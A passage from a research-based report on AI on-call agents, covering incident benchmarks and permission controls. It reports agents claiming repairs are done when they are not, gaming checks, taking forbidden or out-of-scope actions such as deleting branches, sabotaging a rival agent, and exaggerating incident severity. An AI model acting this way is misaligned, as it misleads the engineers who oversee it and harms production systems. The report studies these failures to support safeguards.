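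In one case, response times in the shop's product catalog rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported that someone had put an artificial delay in the code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. It may have been right partly because Wang and colleagues give each agent a list of the possible components and faults, and an artificial delay is a reasonable guess when it is on the list. An agent in production has no such list.

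During an incident, the engineer doesn't yet know the correct answer and can only tell a sound diagnosis from a lucky guess by looking at the evidence. How the agent reached a correct diagnosis often won't matter if the fix is a restart, but it matters for a repair, because someone has to know exactly which setting or line of code to change.

Relying on error messages also fails when a fault doesn't produce any. The hardest faults on the ticket site slowed it down while its services still appeared healthy. GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults there and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The best model diagnosed 29% of the hard faults.

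None of the eleven models was among the strongest by late 2026, so current agents would probably score higher. The setup around the model also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, first in a basic loop and then in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the ticket site, Codex raised the share of investigations with complete evidence from 38% to 81% and the share of correct answers from 55% to 67%, while using about 60% more tokens. A company can therefore get much better supported findings, and somewhat more accurate ones, without waiting for a better model.

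Every case in Cloud-OpsBench contains a fault, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that always finds something to blame. In production, that agent would treat false alarms as incidents. Other benchmarks may not check the evidence behind a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues group SREGym, on which Devin Oncall got its perfect score, with ORCA-bench and several other live-environment tests, and say that such tests focus mainly on the final answer.

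### Lessons that mislead the next investigation

Most on-call agents start an investigation with some prior knowledge. *The Long Game*, published by SIGOPS, a society for operating-systems researchers, describes agents that consult earlier postmortems and so begin with a specific hypothesis about where the fault is. Anthropic's agent keeps a file recording what happened in each incident, the root cause, the fix, and anything else worth remembering, and reads it at the start of every investigation. This saves time when an old fault returns, but it also leads the agent to favor an explanation before it has seen any telemetry.

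Suppose someone rolls back the configuration change on the checkout night. The service restarts, errors fall, and the agent records a bad configuration change as the root cause. The next time the pool fills up, the agent reads that record and looks for a configuration change first, and in a busy company it will usually find one. If it blames that change too, its records will contain two incidents that appear to confirm each other. At Anthropic, the team adds a pattern to the agent's investigation playbook once it has appeared often enough, so a repeated mistake could look like an established fact.

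The Kiro team's agent is even more exposed to bad lessons, because the team stores each correction once and adds it to every future session. It has collected hundreds of corrections over thousands of investigations. Somarouthu admits that this process has failed, because the software that captures lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Stray text stored this way can influence unrelated investigations, and an engineer who reads the resulting diagnosis may have no reason to suspect the agent's memory.

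Even accurate lessons can mislead an agent if they come from a different fault. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of GPT-5's successful investigations of incidents with similar reported symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the ticket site. Condensing the investigations into runbooks helped a little on average, but one model's accuracy on the shop fell from 70% to 63%. The researchers point out that an agent has to choose relevant experience before it knows the cause, and similar symptoms can have different causes.

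Human review can remove some of the bad lessons. Kiro's agent drafts new playbooks after unfamiliar incidents, and engineers review them much as they would code. The agent also corrects any documentation that misled it, so that the same error doesn't return. Reviewers are less likely to notice when a lesson has become outdated.

A better defense is the advice in one entry of Anthropic's file to "query the data first, then theorize." Claude recorded it after Malhotra assumed something from a configuration file before checking the metrics. An agent should also treat its own memory as a source of hypotheses to test.

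### Bad advice from an old wiki

In early March 2026, some customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts on Amazon's shopping site and app. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment." The *Financial Times* then reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, some of them involving AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week, including one that lasted six hours.

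Amazon published a rebuttal. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in this incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Much of the rest is in dispute:

| Point | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
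| The meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |
| New rules | Senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | No such requirement exists |

Roytburg adds that the *Financial Times* saw both versions of the document and reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. In internal documents that CNBC obtained, the executive in charge wrote that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

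Amazon doesn't say which outage followed from the wiki advice, so blaming the AI tool for the six-hour failure would be unjustified. Amazon also doesn't say whether the engineer was responding to an alert or making a routine change.

Even by Amazon's own account, its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept. The company says the real problem was that its systems let one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That may well be true, but if the engineer wouldn't have made the change without the AI's advice, the advice was also a cause. Amazon's best defense would be that the engineer could have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake without AI.

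A person who opens an old page may notice the date of the last edit or the name of a system the company no longer uses. An AI tool's summary can leave out these clues and state old information as confidently as current information.

The incident matters for on-call agents because the harm didn't depend on the tool being able to change production. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the Kiro agent's tool calls only read data, and describes such calls as safe and reversible. They are safe for the system the agent reads from, but the agent's conclusions go to an engineer who can change production, and who may be tired, in a hurry, and inclined to trust an agent that has been right before.

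Suppose a similar mistake happened on the checkout night. The shop's wiki lists a database limit of 500 connections, so a read-only agent advises the engineer to raise the pool limit to 400. If the team has since moved to a smaller database with a limit of 200, the checkout service could take every connection and bring down the other services that share the database. The agent could prevent this with one more read-only query to check the database's current limit.

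## Whether an agent can repair a fault and know that it is fixed

Suppose the shop's agent checks the database's limit, raises the connection pool to a size the database can support, and sees checkout errors fall back to 0.1% at 03:10. The alert clears. The agent has repaired the checkout only if three things are true:

1. The checkout keeps working under its normal load.
2. The change hasn't harmed anything else.
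3. The fix survives a restart.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) defines a successful repair in much the same way, and its test of AI agents is the most thorough attempt so far to check all three.

A quiet alarm at 03:10 is weak evidence for any of them. Few people shop at that hour, so the larger pool may not fill up until customers arrive at 08:00. The extra connections may slow down a stock report that uses the same database, which the checkout alert doesn't measure. And if the agent changed the limit only in the running service, the next release will restart it with the old limit from the configuration file. Waiting after acting, as AI Operator does, helps only if the wait is long enough for one of these problems to appear.

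A bigger pool could still be the right mitigation at 03:10, and the engineer can look for the slow requests in the morning. But the agent has to report it as a mitigation, because an engineer who reads that the checkout is fixed has no reason to look for them.

### Fixes that failed in a live system

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes eight database incidents in production software that sends marketing messages for a large technology company. Pinto used Claude Code to diagnose and fix them over ten days. Claude Code ran mostly on an open model from DeepSeek, and on Claude Opus for about 17% of its calls.

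One fix removed only the symptom. Servers kept running out of memory because one step loaded an entire audience of customers at once. Doubling the memory limit stopped the crashes, but the team put off rewriting the step, so it still loaded everyone at once. Once the crashes stopped, another fault became visible.

That fault was a program waiting for a database row that the program itself had locked. Claude Code changed the program to save its work earlier, which should have released the lock, but 12 more failures then appeared in the logs in six minutes. Claude Code's third attempt at a fix worked.

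In another case, two processes were each waiting for a lock that the other held. Claude Code's fix made the program undo its work and try again, but this also erased unsaved work from an earlier step and caused a new error. Claude Code had written a comment in the code explaining why the change was safe.

Seven of the eight incidents ended with a fix that held. But in all five that depended on many processes using the database at once, the first diagnosis was wrong or the first fix failed. Each failed fix took a release of about twelve minutes, plus the time to see whether it had worked. On one earlier occasion, Claude Code reported a fix that had never been applied to the code, and later noticed this itself.

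Pinto mainly blames a lack of access. Claude Code couldn't see which process held which lock, and at one point it had to release new code to production to find out. Without that access, it is hard to confirm a fix as well as to find a cause. Yet in four of the five difficult incidents Claude Code also made a reasoning error, and an engineer who understood the database had to judge its theories and verify that the fixes held. This is one participant's account of eight incidents, so it can't show how often agents fail this way.

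### How Incident-Arena checks a repair

Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks on three applications: Saleor, open-source software for online shops; ERPNext, open-source software for running a business; and their own chat system, modeled on Slack, with 45 services. Thirteen of the tasks use the chat system. Each task starts a fresh copy of the application with simulated users and plants one or more faults in it. A fault may be a wrong setting, a bug in the code, or a problem that appears only after the system has been running for a while.

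The agent gets a short description of the problem and one hour to work on it. It can read metrics and logs, but it can change only a few things. When it finishes, ordinary software checks the result in two parts.

For three minutes, the outcome gate measures errors, response times and the share of successful requests while the simulated users continue to use the application. All three measurements must be within limits that the researchers set by measuring the healthy application.

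The safety gate restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, then checks that the fix is still in place. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. An agent must pass both gates to pass the task. On every task, a scripted correct repair passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.

These gates cover all three requirements for a repair, but the outcome gate's three minutes are too short to catch a connection pool that takes five hours to fill.

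Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 3,000 trials. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort, had a headline pass rate of 64.3%, although the paper's task-by-task results for that configuration come to 60%. Averaged over all effort levels, pass rates were 59% for GPT-6 Astra, 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. The other seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3, had pass rates between 26% and 39%.

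On-call work also requires consistency, because the same fault often returns. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-6 Astra had only a 41% chance of passing the same task three times in a row.

### What went wrong

Fu and colleagues classify 1,948 failures. Many of them had more than one thing wrong, so the rows overlap.

| What went wrong | Failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left the fault or its damage behind | 809 | Duplicate records remained after the fix |
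| The fix didn't last | 782 | A restart undid it, or the trigger brought the fault back |
| The agent reported success too early | 756 | The service was still too slow or still failing under load |
| The agent changed something off-limits | 448 | It altered a part of the system unrelated to the fault |
| The agent never reported that it had finished | 317 | It ran out of time or steps |

Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it still reported that the job was done. Only 15 of the 595 passed. In the checkout incident, an agent would make this mistake if it raised the pool limit, saw the errors fall, and never looked for the requests holding the connections.

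Some agents also tried to satisfy the checks instead of repairing the system. It is hard to say how often this happened, because the four AI models that reviewed the trials disagreed widely. One flagged 68% of trials as at least suspicious and another flagged 15%. Most of the flagged behavior didn't affect the result, and no reviewer put more than 3.2% of trials in the most serious category.

### When the right fix isn't enough

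The most surprising result in Fu and colleagues is that agents often failed even after taking every action in the reference solution. Of the 2,967 trials with a usable record of the agent's actions, 1,638 included all of these actions, but only 59% of those passed. The agents had enough time, since they typically took their first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour they had.

In 340 of the remaining 672 failures, the agent failed only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often the fault had left damage, such as a backlog or inconsistent records, that the agent never cleared. Most of these services stayed outside their limits for the whole graded period, so the agent had to notice the damage and clean it up, not just wait a few more minutes.

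In another 329, the agent failed a safety check. Fu and colleagues describe these agents as undoing their own success, and some did. For example, 38 fixed a connection pool and then raised it past its maximum. But the largest group, 145, correctly tried moving a maintenance job and chose a time that was still unsafe, so arguably they never fixed the fault. The figure of 1,638 probably overstates how often the agents had solved the problem.

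The researchers also looked at what agents did after their last correct action:

| After the fix | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed nothing else | 638 | 70% |
| The agent made further changes | 931 | 53% |
| It reported success within 2 minutes | 441 | 72% |
| It took 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 60% |
| It took 10 minutes or more | 143 | 19% |

A likely reason quick agents did better is that agents stop when they see a healthy service and keep working when they see trouble. The result therefore doesn't imply that agents should stop sooner, and many failed by stopping too early. Quick agents also did better than slow ones on the same task in eleven of the twelve tasks where a comparison was possible. This rules out harder tasks as the sole explanation for the slow agents' results, but one attempt at a task can still go worse than another.

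Fu and colleagues recommend verifying the repair under load and then leaving it alone. This is good advice, but their data don't show that more checking helps. Agents that made nine or more read-only checks after the fix passed 52% of the time, compared with about 65% for those that made fewer. The agents that checked more may have done so because something looked wrong.

What an agent checks probably matters more than how often it checks. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed one task so that an outside process re-created the database fault about once a second, which meant no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that the fault was resolved, each time just after a test write that succeeded before the fault came back. A few writes spread over a minute would probably have exposed the recurring fault. On the unmodified task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and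 reported it correctly.

More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with the same five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. With only 20 tasks, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 14. The pass rate rose by 9.7 points on tasks with several faults but fell by 3.1 on single-fault tasks. Perhaps more reasoning helps an agent suspect a second fault, but the agent still needs to watch the service after the change.

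### Why agents solved SREGym first

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) describes a similar test with 90 problems. The agent works on a live system, submits a diagnosis, and then tries to stop the failure. Some runs add unrelated disturbances, such as a component that crashes and recovers, to see whether they distract the agent. The best combination of agent and model tested, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, got both the diagnosis and the fix right in 61% of runs without disturbances and 54% of runs with them. The other models tested were GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

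Newer models soon beat these results, at least on SREGym-Lite, the short version of the test, which has 17 faults. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin Oncall scored 100% with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and that a rival agent, CloudThinker, matched it with GPT-6 Astra. The best published score for Claude Sonnet 5 had been 45%.

GPT-6 Astra therefore got a perfect score on one test and averaged 59% on the other. Differences in the software around the model may account for some of the gap, but the tests were also different.

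| | SREGym | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Mostly demonstration systems | Two real products and a large chat system |
| What the agent may change | Almost anything in the cluster | A few permitted things |
| Diagnosis | A language model grades it | Not graded |
| Check on the service | Whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy | Three minutes of measurements under load |
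| Restart or repeated trigger | No such check described | Yes |
| Changes outside the fault | No such check described | Yes |

SREGym checks the state of the live system instead of the alert, which makes it a stronger test than the older ITBench. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, repeatedly restarting components clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing anything. But an agent could still pass SREGym with a fix that the next restart would undo, or with an unnecessary change to another service.

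The extra checks appear to make a large difference in results from Fu and colleagues. In their count by gate, 2,129 of the 3,000 trials (71%) passed the outcome gate, but 990 of those failed the safety gate, leaving 38% that passed both. Without the safety gate, the average pass rate would have been nearly twice as high. The count of 1,948 failures comes from a separate tally with 87 more failures, so the two sets of numbers don't match exactly.

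One task closely resembles the checkout night. A chat service has too few database connections and a second fault in its channel membership settings. The service recovered in all 150 trials, so a company that watched only the error rate would have counted 150 successful repairs, but only 15 agents passed the safety gate.

Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to target weaknesses in current models, so the low scores are partly a result of that selection. They also hid the checks from the agents. Although they looked for unfair tasks, some agents may have broken a limit they had little chance of discovering. Engineers face unwritten limits too, but they can ask a colleague about them.

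SREGym-Lite has only 17 faults. If each fault is counted once, the formula for clean incidents gives an upper bound of about 16% on the error rate after 17 successes. The full set also includes very difficult problems. In one, a disk returned occasional errors, and every agent blamed the application without examining the disk. Those agents ran on older models, and a perfect score on SREGym-Lite doesn't show how newer models would do on the rest of the set.

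### A correct diagnosis followed by the wrong action

An agent can also identify what is broken and still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured this with R2Act, a test of 302 incidents on Online Boutique, a demonstration online shop. They tested models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families but did not give version numbers. Each model read the logs and metrics, named the faulty service and the kind of fault, and wrote a repair plan.

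In the strongest setup, the models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8% to 60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when a model had both the service and the kind of fault right, its plan was invalid 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. The results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Valid repair | Valid plans, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | Run more copies of the service | 100% |
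| Failed component | Restart it | 92–100% |
| Slow network | Restart the service | 92–100% |
| Too little memory | Raise the memory limit | 29–65% |
| Failing web requests | Roll back the routing configuration | 15–100% |
| Failing DNS lookups | Repair the lookup of the service's address | 0% |

The models did well when the fix was a restart or more capacity, and badly when they had to find a particular setting. This is worrying for on-call work because a restart is also the action most likely to quiet an alarm without removing the cause.

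The zeros probably overstate how badly the models did, because a valid DNS plan has to name the exact dependency to repair, and Qi and colleagues say that plans often left it out. Across all faults, about 30% of the invalid plans had a plausible action but were incomplete or badly formed, while two-thirds chose the wrong action. The researchers also tried a fixed table that matched each kind of fault to a standard action. Given the correct diagnosis every time, the table produced valid plans for 59.9% of incidents, almost the same as the best model after a correct diagnosis. So even a correct diagnosis, such as "DNS fault in the shopping cart", may not give anyone enough information to write a complete plan.

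Qi and colleagues then carried out Qwen's plans on a live copy of the shop. All 146 plans they had rated valid restored the service. However, they counted a recovery only if the plan was valid, so the experiment can't show whether any of the other 156 would have worked.

The R2Act test creates its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as failed lookups. Clark and colleagues object to tests built this way because the system has no real defect and the only true repair is to switch the tool off.

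SREGym's results are more encouraging. Its agents stopped the failure in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one. The main reason is probably that they could act, look at the result and try again, while the models in R2Act wrote a single plan. One agent, Stratus, averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

Trying one fix after another is reasonable on a test system, but in production every attempt affects customers. Suppose the shop's agent restarts the checkout, then rolls back the configuration change, then raises the pool limit. The errors stop, but the agent has also undone a change that somebody wanted. A successful repair should therefore include reversing the attempts that didn't help, which the agent can do only if it has kept track of them.

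### Database administrators and database agents

The checkout fault traces to a database, and companies have specialists for databases. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared human database administrators with AI agents on 106 faults in live PostgreSQL databases. A repair succeeded if it brought measurable recovery or removed the fault without breaking safety rules. The administrators succeeded in 93.4% of cases, and the best automated system in 17.9%.

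On average, the automated systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults correctly, reached the required outcome in 19.6% of runs, and did so safely in 12.4%. Even on the easy faults, they made safe repairs in only 19.6% of runs on average, so the difficulty of the faults doesn't explain why they did worse than the administrators.

The July study by Chen and colleagues is the clearest evidence that people were better at repair, but it may be out of date. It covered six systems based on general-purpose models and two database agents that ran on GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer, and SREGym-Lite shows how much scores can rise in a few months.

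A later test suggests that databases remain difficult for agents. In November, *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 454 faults. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most of the others scored below 45. The score combines the database's performance after the repair with a language model's grade for the written diagnosis, so it isn't the share of faults repaired and can't be compared with the administrators' 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues also chose faults that an earlier agent had found difficult. Measuring how much of the gap has closed would require running the newer models on the faults that the administrators repaired, under the same safety rules.

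## Limiting what the agent can change

Suppose the shop's agent trusts the outdated wiki and decides to let the checkout open 400 connections to a database that accepts only 200. The agent has already made its mistake, so whatever stops the change has to be outside the model. How tight that limit should be depends on four questions that people often run together:

| Question | Answer on the checkout night | Where the answer comes from |
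|---|---|---|
| What can the agent technically do? | Change any service in the shop, including the database | The access rights of the account it uses |
| What has someone told it that it may do? | Restart or reconfigure the checkout service | Its instructions |
| What does the task require? | One change to one setting | The fault |
| What did the user mean? | Get customers buying again without breaking anything else | The engineer, who may never have said so |

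*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which access controls enforce, from delegation. Delegation is the work somebody has assigned, and it usually depends on process and review. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has made an unauthorized change, even if no software blocked it.

An agent's task usually requires much less access than its account allows. The principle of least privilege is to grant only the access a job needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this principle to an agent's current task and calls for explicit authorization of any further access. Few companies limit access this tightly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.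 They also describe a common type of GitHub credential that gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository requires two read-only tools.

The user's intent may not be written down anywhere. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents took unwanted initiative. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches. Another tried to run migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a production database.

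### Why an instruction is not a permission

If the agent is instructed in its prompt to restart only the checkout service, the model will usually obey, but its next action also depends on the thousands of lines of logs it processes along with that instruction. Permissions on the agent's account don't depend on the model, because other software checks each request against them and refuses any that they don't allow.

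Telling an agent what it may touch does make a difference. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, with and without a statement of what they were allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped when it had the statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. The researchers suspect that the statement lets an agent check its actions against a text instead of working out the boundary for itself, so the result may not carry over to jobs where nobody has listed the limits.

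The software around the model had a larger effect. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, agents went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which had more permissive settings, they did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which program ran it.

Newer models still exceed their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks and deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't, though agents that ask may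 also be more careful in other ways.

An instruction can also disappear during a long investigation, when the software around the model shortens the transcript or replays part of it after an error. Suppose the shop's engineer tells the agent at 03:05 that it may restart the checkout once. If the transcript no longer shows that the agent has already done so, the agent may restart it again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording authorizations, and how often the agent has used them, outside the prompt.

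### When the instruction is vague

Engineers often give orders that a colleague would understand and a stranger wouldn't, such as "delete the old one." Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how agents handle them. Their test, UnderSpecBench, came out in July and contains 69 routine operations jobs, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, and varied three things:

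- **Intent**, or how clearly the instruction states the action, at four levels.
- **Target**, or how precisely it identifies the thing to change, at four levels from a unique name to a phrase that fits several candidates.
- **Blast radius**, or how much of the system the action can harm if it is wrong, at two levels: a contained system or a shared one, such as production.

The system and the correct action stayed the same. Ordinary software compared the system before and after each run and counted an agent as overstepping if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job needed. No agent had to ask for confirmation.

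| Agent | Model | Acted safely | Overstepped | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

All five combinations overstepped more often than they did the job safely. Among the runs in which the agent acted at all, 55.8% to 67.8% crossed a boundary. (The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the results table shows otherwise.)

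Naming the target helped most. When the instruction identified it uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Clear intent helped less, with 50.9% safe at the clearest level and 29.4% at the vaguest. Agents were hardly more careful when more damage was possible, as in production. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the risk was contained and 64.0% when it wasn't.

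Ji and colleagues also recommend software that makes it easy for an agent to ask the user questions, but their results only weakly support this. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped equally often in both and acted safely less often in Codex. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions more than wrong ones.

The agents exceeded the necessary scope most often on the kind of work on-call agents do. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic jobs and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring jobs, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on other kinds of jobs. These on-call jobs go through shared mechanisms such as routing rules, where a change meant for one service can affect others.

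The models were small or are now outdated, so stronger ones would probably overstep less. But an alert is vaguer than most of these instructions. For example, it may show that 4% of checkouts are failing without specifying an action or a target, so the on-call agent has to choose both.

### What each control prevents

A company can limit the effects of an agent's wrong guesses, even though it can't make every alert precise. It usually needs several controls because an agent can go wrong in several ways.

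Google first gives its agents their own identities and grants them access only when they need it. An agent that carries its developer's standing credentials can do everything the developer can, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that one bad prompt could then bring down the company's services worldwide. Separate identities let Google reserve some actions for people, see which changes an agent made, and revoke an agent's access without locking anyone out.

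A separate account with too much access is still dangerous, so some systems grant access for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a program that predicts which permissions a task needs from its description. Limits based on an employee's department removed 27.9% of access, weighted by risk, compared with granting everything. Adding the program raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set for practical use. The 84.4% includes those wrongly removed permissions.

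Noyan used written office tasks, whose purpose is known from the start. An on-call agent learns what its task is by investigating, so nobody can tell in advance that it will need to change, for example, a connection pool. It makes sense to grant read access at the start and permission to make changes only after the diagnosis. The agent shouldn't set its own permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included unnecessary ones.

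According to Somarouthu, the Kiro team's software issues credentials for each session, limited to the task the agent has declared. Kanchi argues that setting access for each task isn't achievable at scale because no organization rewrites its access policies for every ticket, but that argument applies to policies people administer by hand. One team's example doesn't prove that task-specific access works everywhere, but it suggests that the obstacle is engineering effort.

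Read-only access by default prevents an agent from accidentally changing anything while it investigates, but the permissions behind the label need checking. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a "Reader" level for diagnosis. An agent at that level also gets a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings, so it could close the alert that would have woken the engineer, even though it can't restart the checkout.

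When an agent does need to make changes, a fixed list of actions keeps it from inventing a command nobody anticipated. *ARBITER* (2026), a system for repairing services on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many servers), keeps this list deliberately short. Every action must come with its target, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the expected effect, and what would trigger a reversal. The shop could list "raise the pool limit" with the condition that all services together stay under the database's current maximum, which would have blocked the change based on the wiki.

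A short list of options may also change what an agent tries to do. Kanchi had pairs of agents compete to finish software releases. Each agent was assigned only its own jobs but could cancel the other's. When the list left out the rival's jobs, no agent interfered with them in any of twelve conditions with 52 runs each, even though the tool to do so was still available. When the list included them and stated the benefit, and the reward depended on beating the rival, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 100 runs. The setup is artificial, since on-call agents don't normally compete, but a company has little reason to show an agent actions it shouldn't take.

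A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it, and it can reveal that the action would affect more of the system than the agent expected. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for Kubernetes in which the person who approves an action sees the result of the dry run. Their approval covers only that exact command and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else. LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, also rechecks the current state before it applies an approved change, and rejects the change if the state is different. A dry run can miss effects that its model of the system doesn't include. For example, it might report that the pool would grow to 400 but miss the effect on the stock report that shares the database.

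Rate limits and circuit breakers guard against repeated changes by cutting an agent off automatically. The breaker in the Kubernetes design hands the incident to a person after several failed repairs of the same thing, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that raised the alert. Repeated restarts that each quiet the checkout alert for an hour would trigger neither rule. The design also limits the number of changes in a given period, which would stop the restarts if the period were long enough.

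### A request to drain a cell

Google combines most of these controls in a layer called Actus, which sits between its agents and production. Suppose the servers in one cell, a cluster of machines, start returning errors. AI Operator decides to drain the cell, which means removing it from the load balancer that distributes users' requests. It has to send Actus a request to do this, because it can't run a script itself.

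Actus begins with planning, giving AI Operator a list of available mitigations filtered for the situation. Once AI Operator chooses to drain the cell, Actus fills in the technical details to turn the request into an exact plan.

For safety, Actus then does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it. Google also assesses the risk at that moment based on factors such as current deployments, other incidents and the time of day. For a drain, ordinary software verifies that there is enough spare capacity and enforces a global rate limit on such changes, applying the same rules to people as to the agent.

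If AI Operator requests L3 to act alone, but a regional traffic peak makes the risk high, Actus lowers the request to L2, holds the drain and asks an SRE to approve it. Otherwise, Actus carries out the plan and keeps checking whether the drain succeeded by monitoring the infrastructure.

Engineers can intervene at any point with what Google calls the "Red Button," which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 from all agents at once. The button is meant for large, confusing outages, when an engineer may not know which agent is making things worse. Someone may still have to finish or reverse a drain that stopped halfway.

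This design's main strength is that its safety doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Even if AI Operator confuses two cells, the drain can go ahead only when the remaining cells can take the traffic. But the checks can establish only that an action is reasonably safe, not that it is useful. Draining a healthy cell could pass every check, and users would keep seeing errors while AI Operator waited for the result.

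L2 also depends on a person reading the request carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably fine, but an SRE who approves nearly everything is a weak check when Actus has found the risk to be high. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus blocks or downgrades a request, or how often people then refuse it.

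An agent can also cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. In another of Kanchi's experiments, two agents each handled a security incident and competed for one escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. A rule-based safeguard and a model-based one each blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident, but neither detected when an agent exaggerated the severity of its own. Under Google's arrangement, AI Operator may act alone only on minor incidents, so an agent that could set the severity could also influence its own permissions. A person or a fixed rule should therefore set the severity.

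### Whose permissions the agent uses

The Kiro team gives its agent read-only access to AWS accounts. The agent can draft fixes as code changes, but a person must review them. This is the most cautious choice, and it suits a team that mainly wants triage.

The agent in the Anthropic build team's on-call channel uses a service account that an administrator set up for it. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the agent shouldn't borrow a user's account. The agent may act long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people may be directing it at once, so it would be unclear whose permissions should apply.

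A shared account can also give people access they didn't have before. A colleague who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic says administrators can limit the channel's access to what its least privileged member has. That is safer, but it conflicts with the company's observation that the teams who benefit most grant "generous access from the start."

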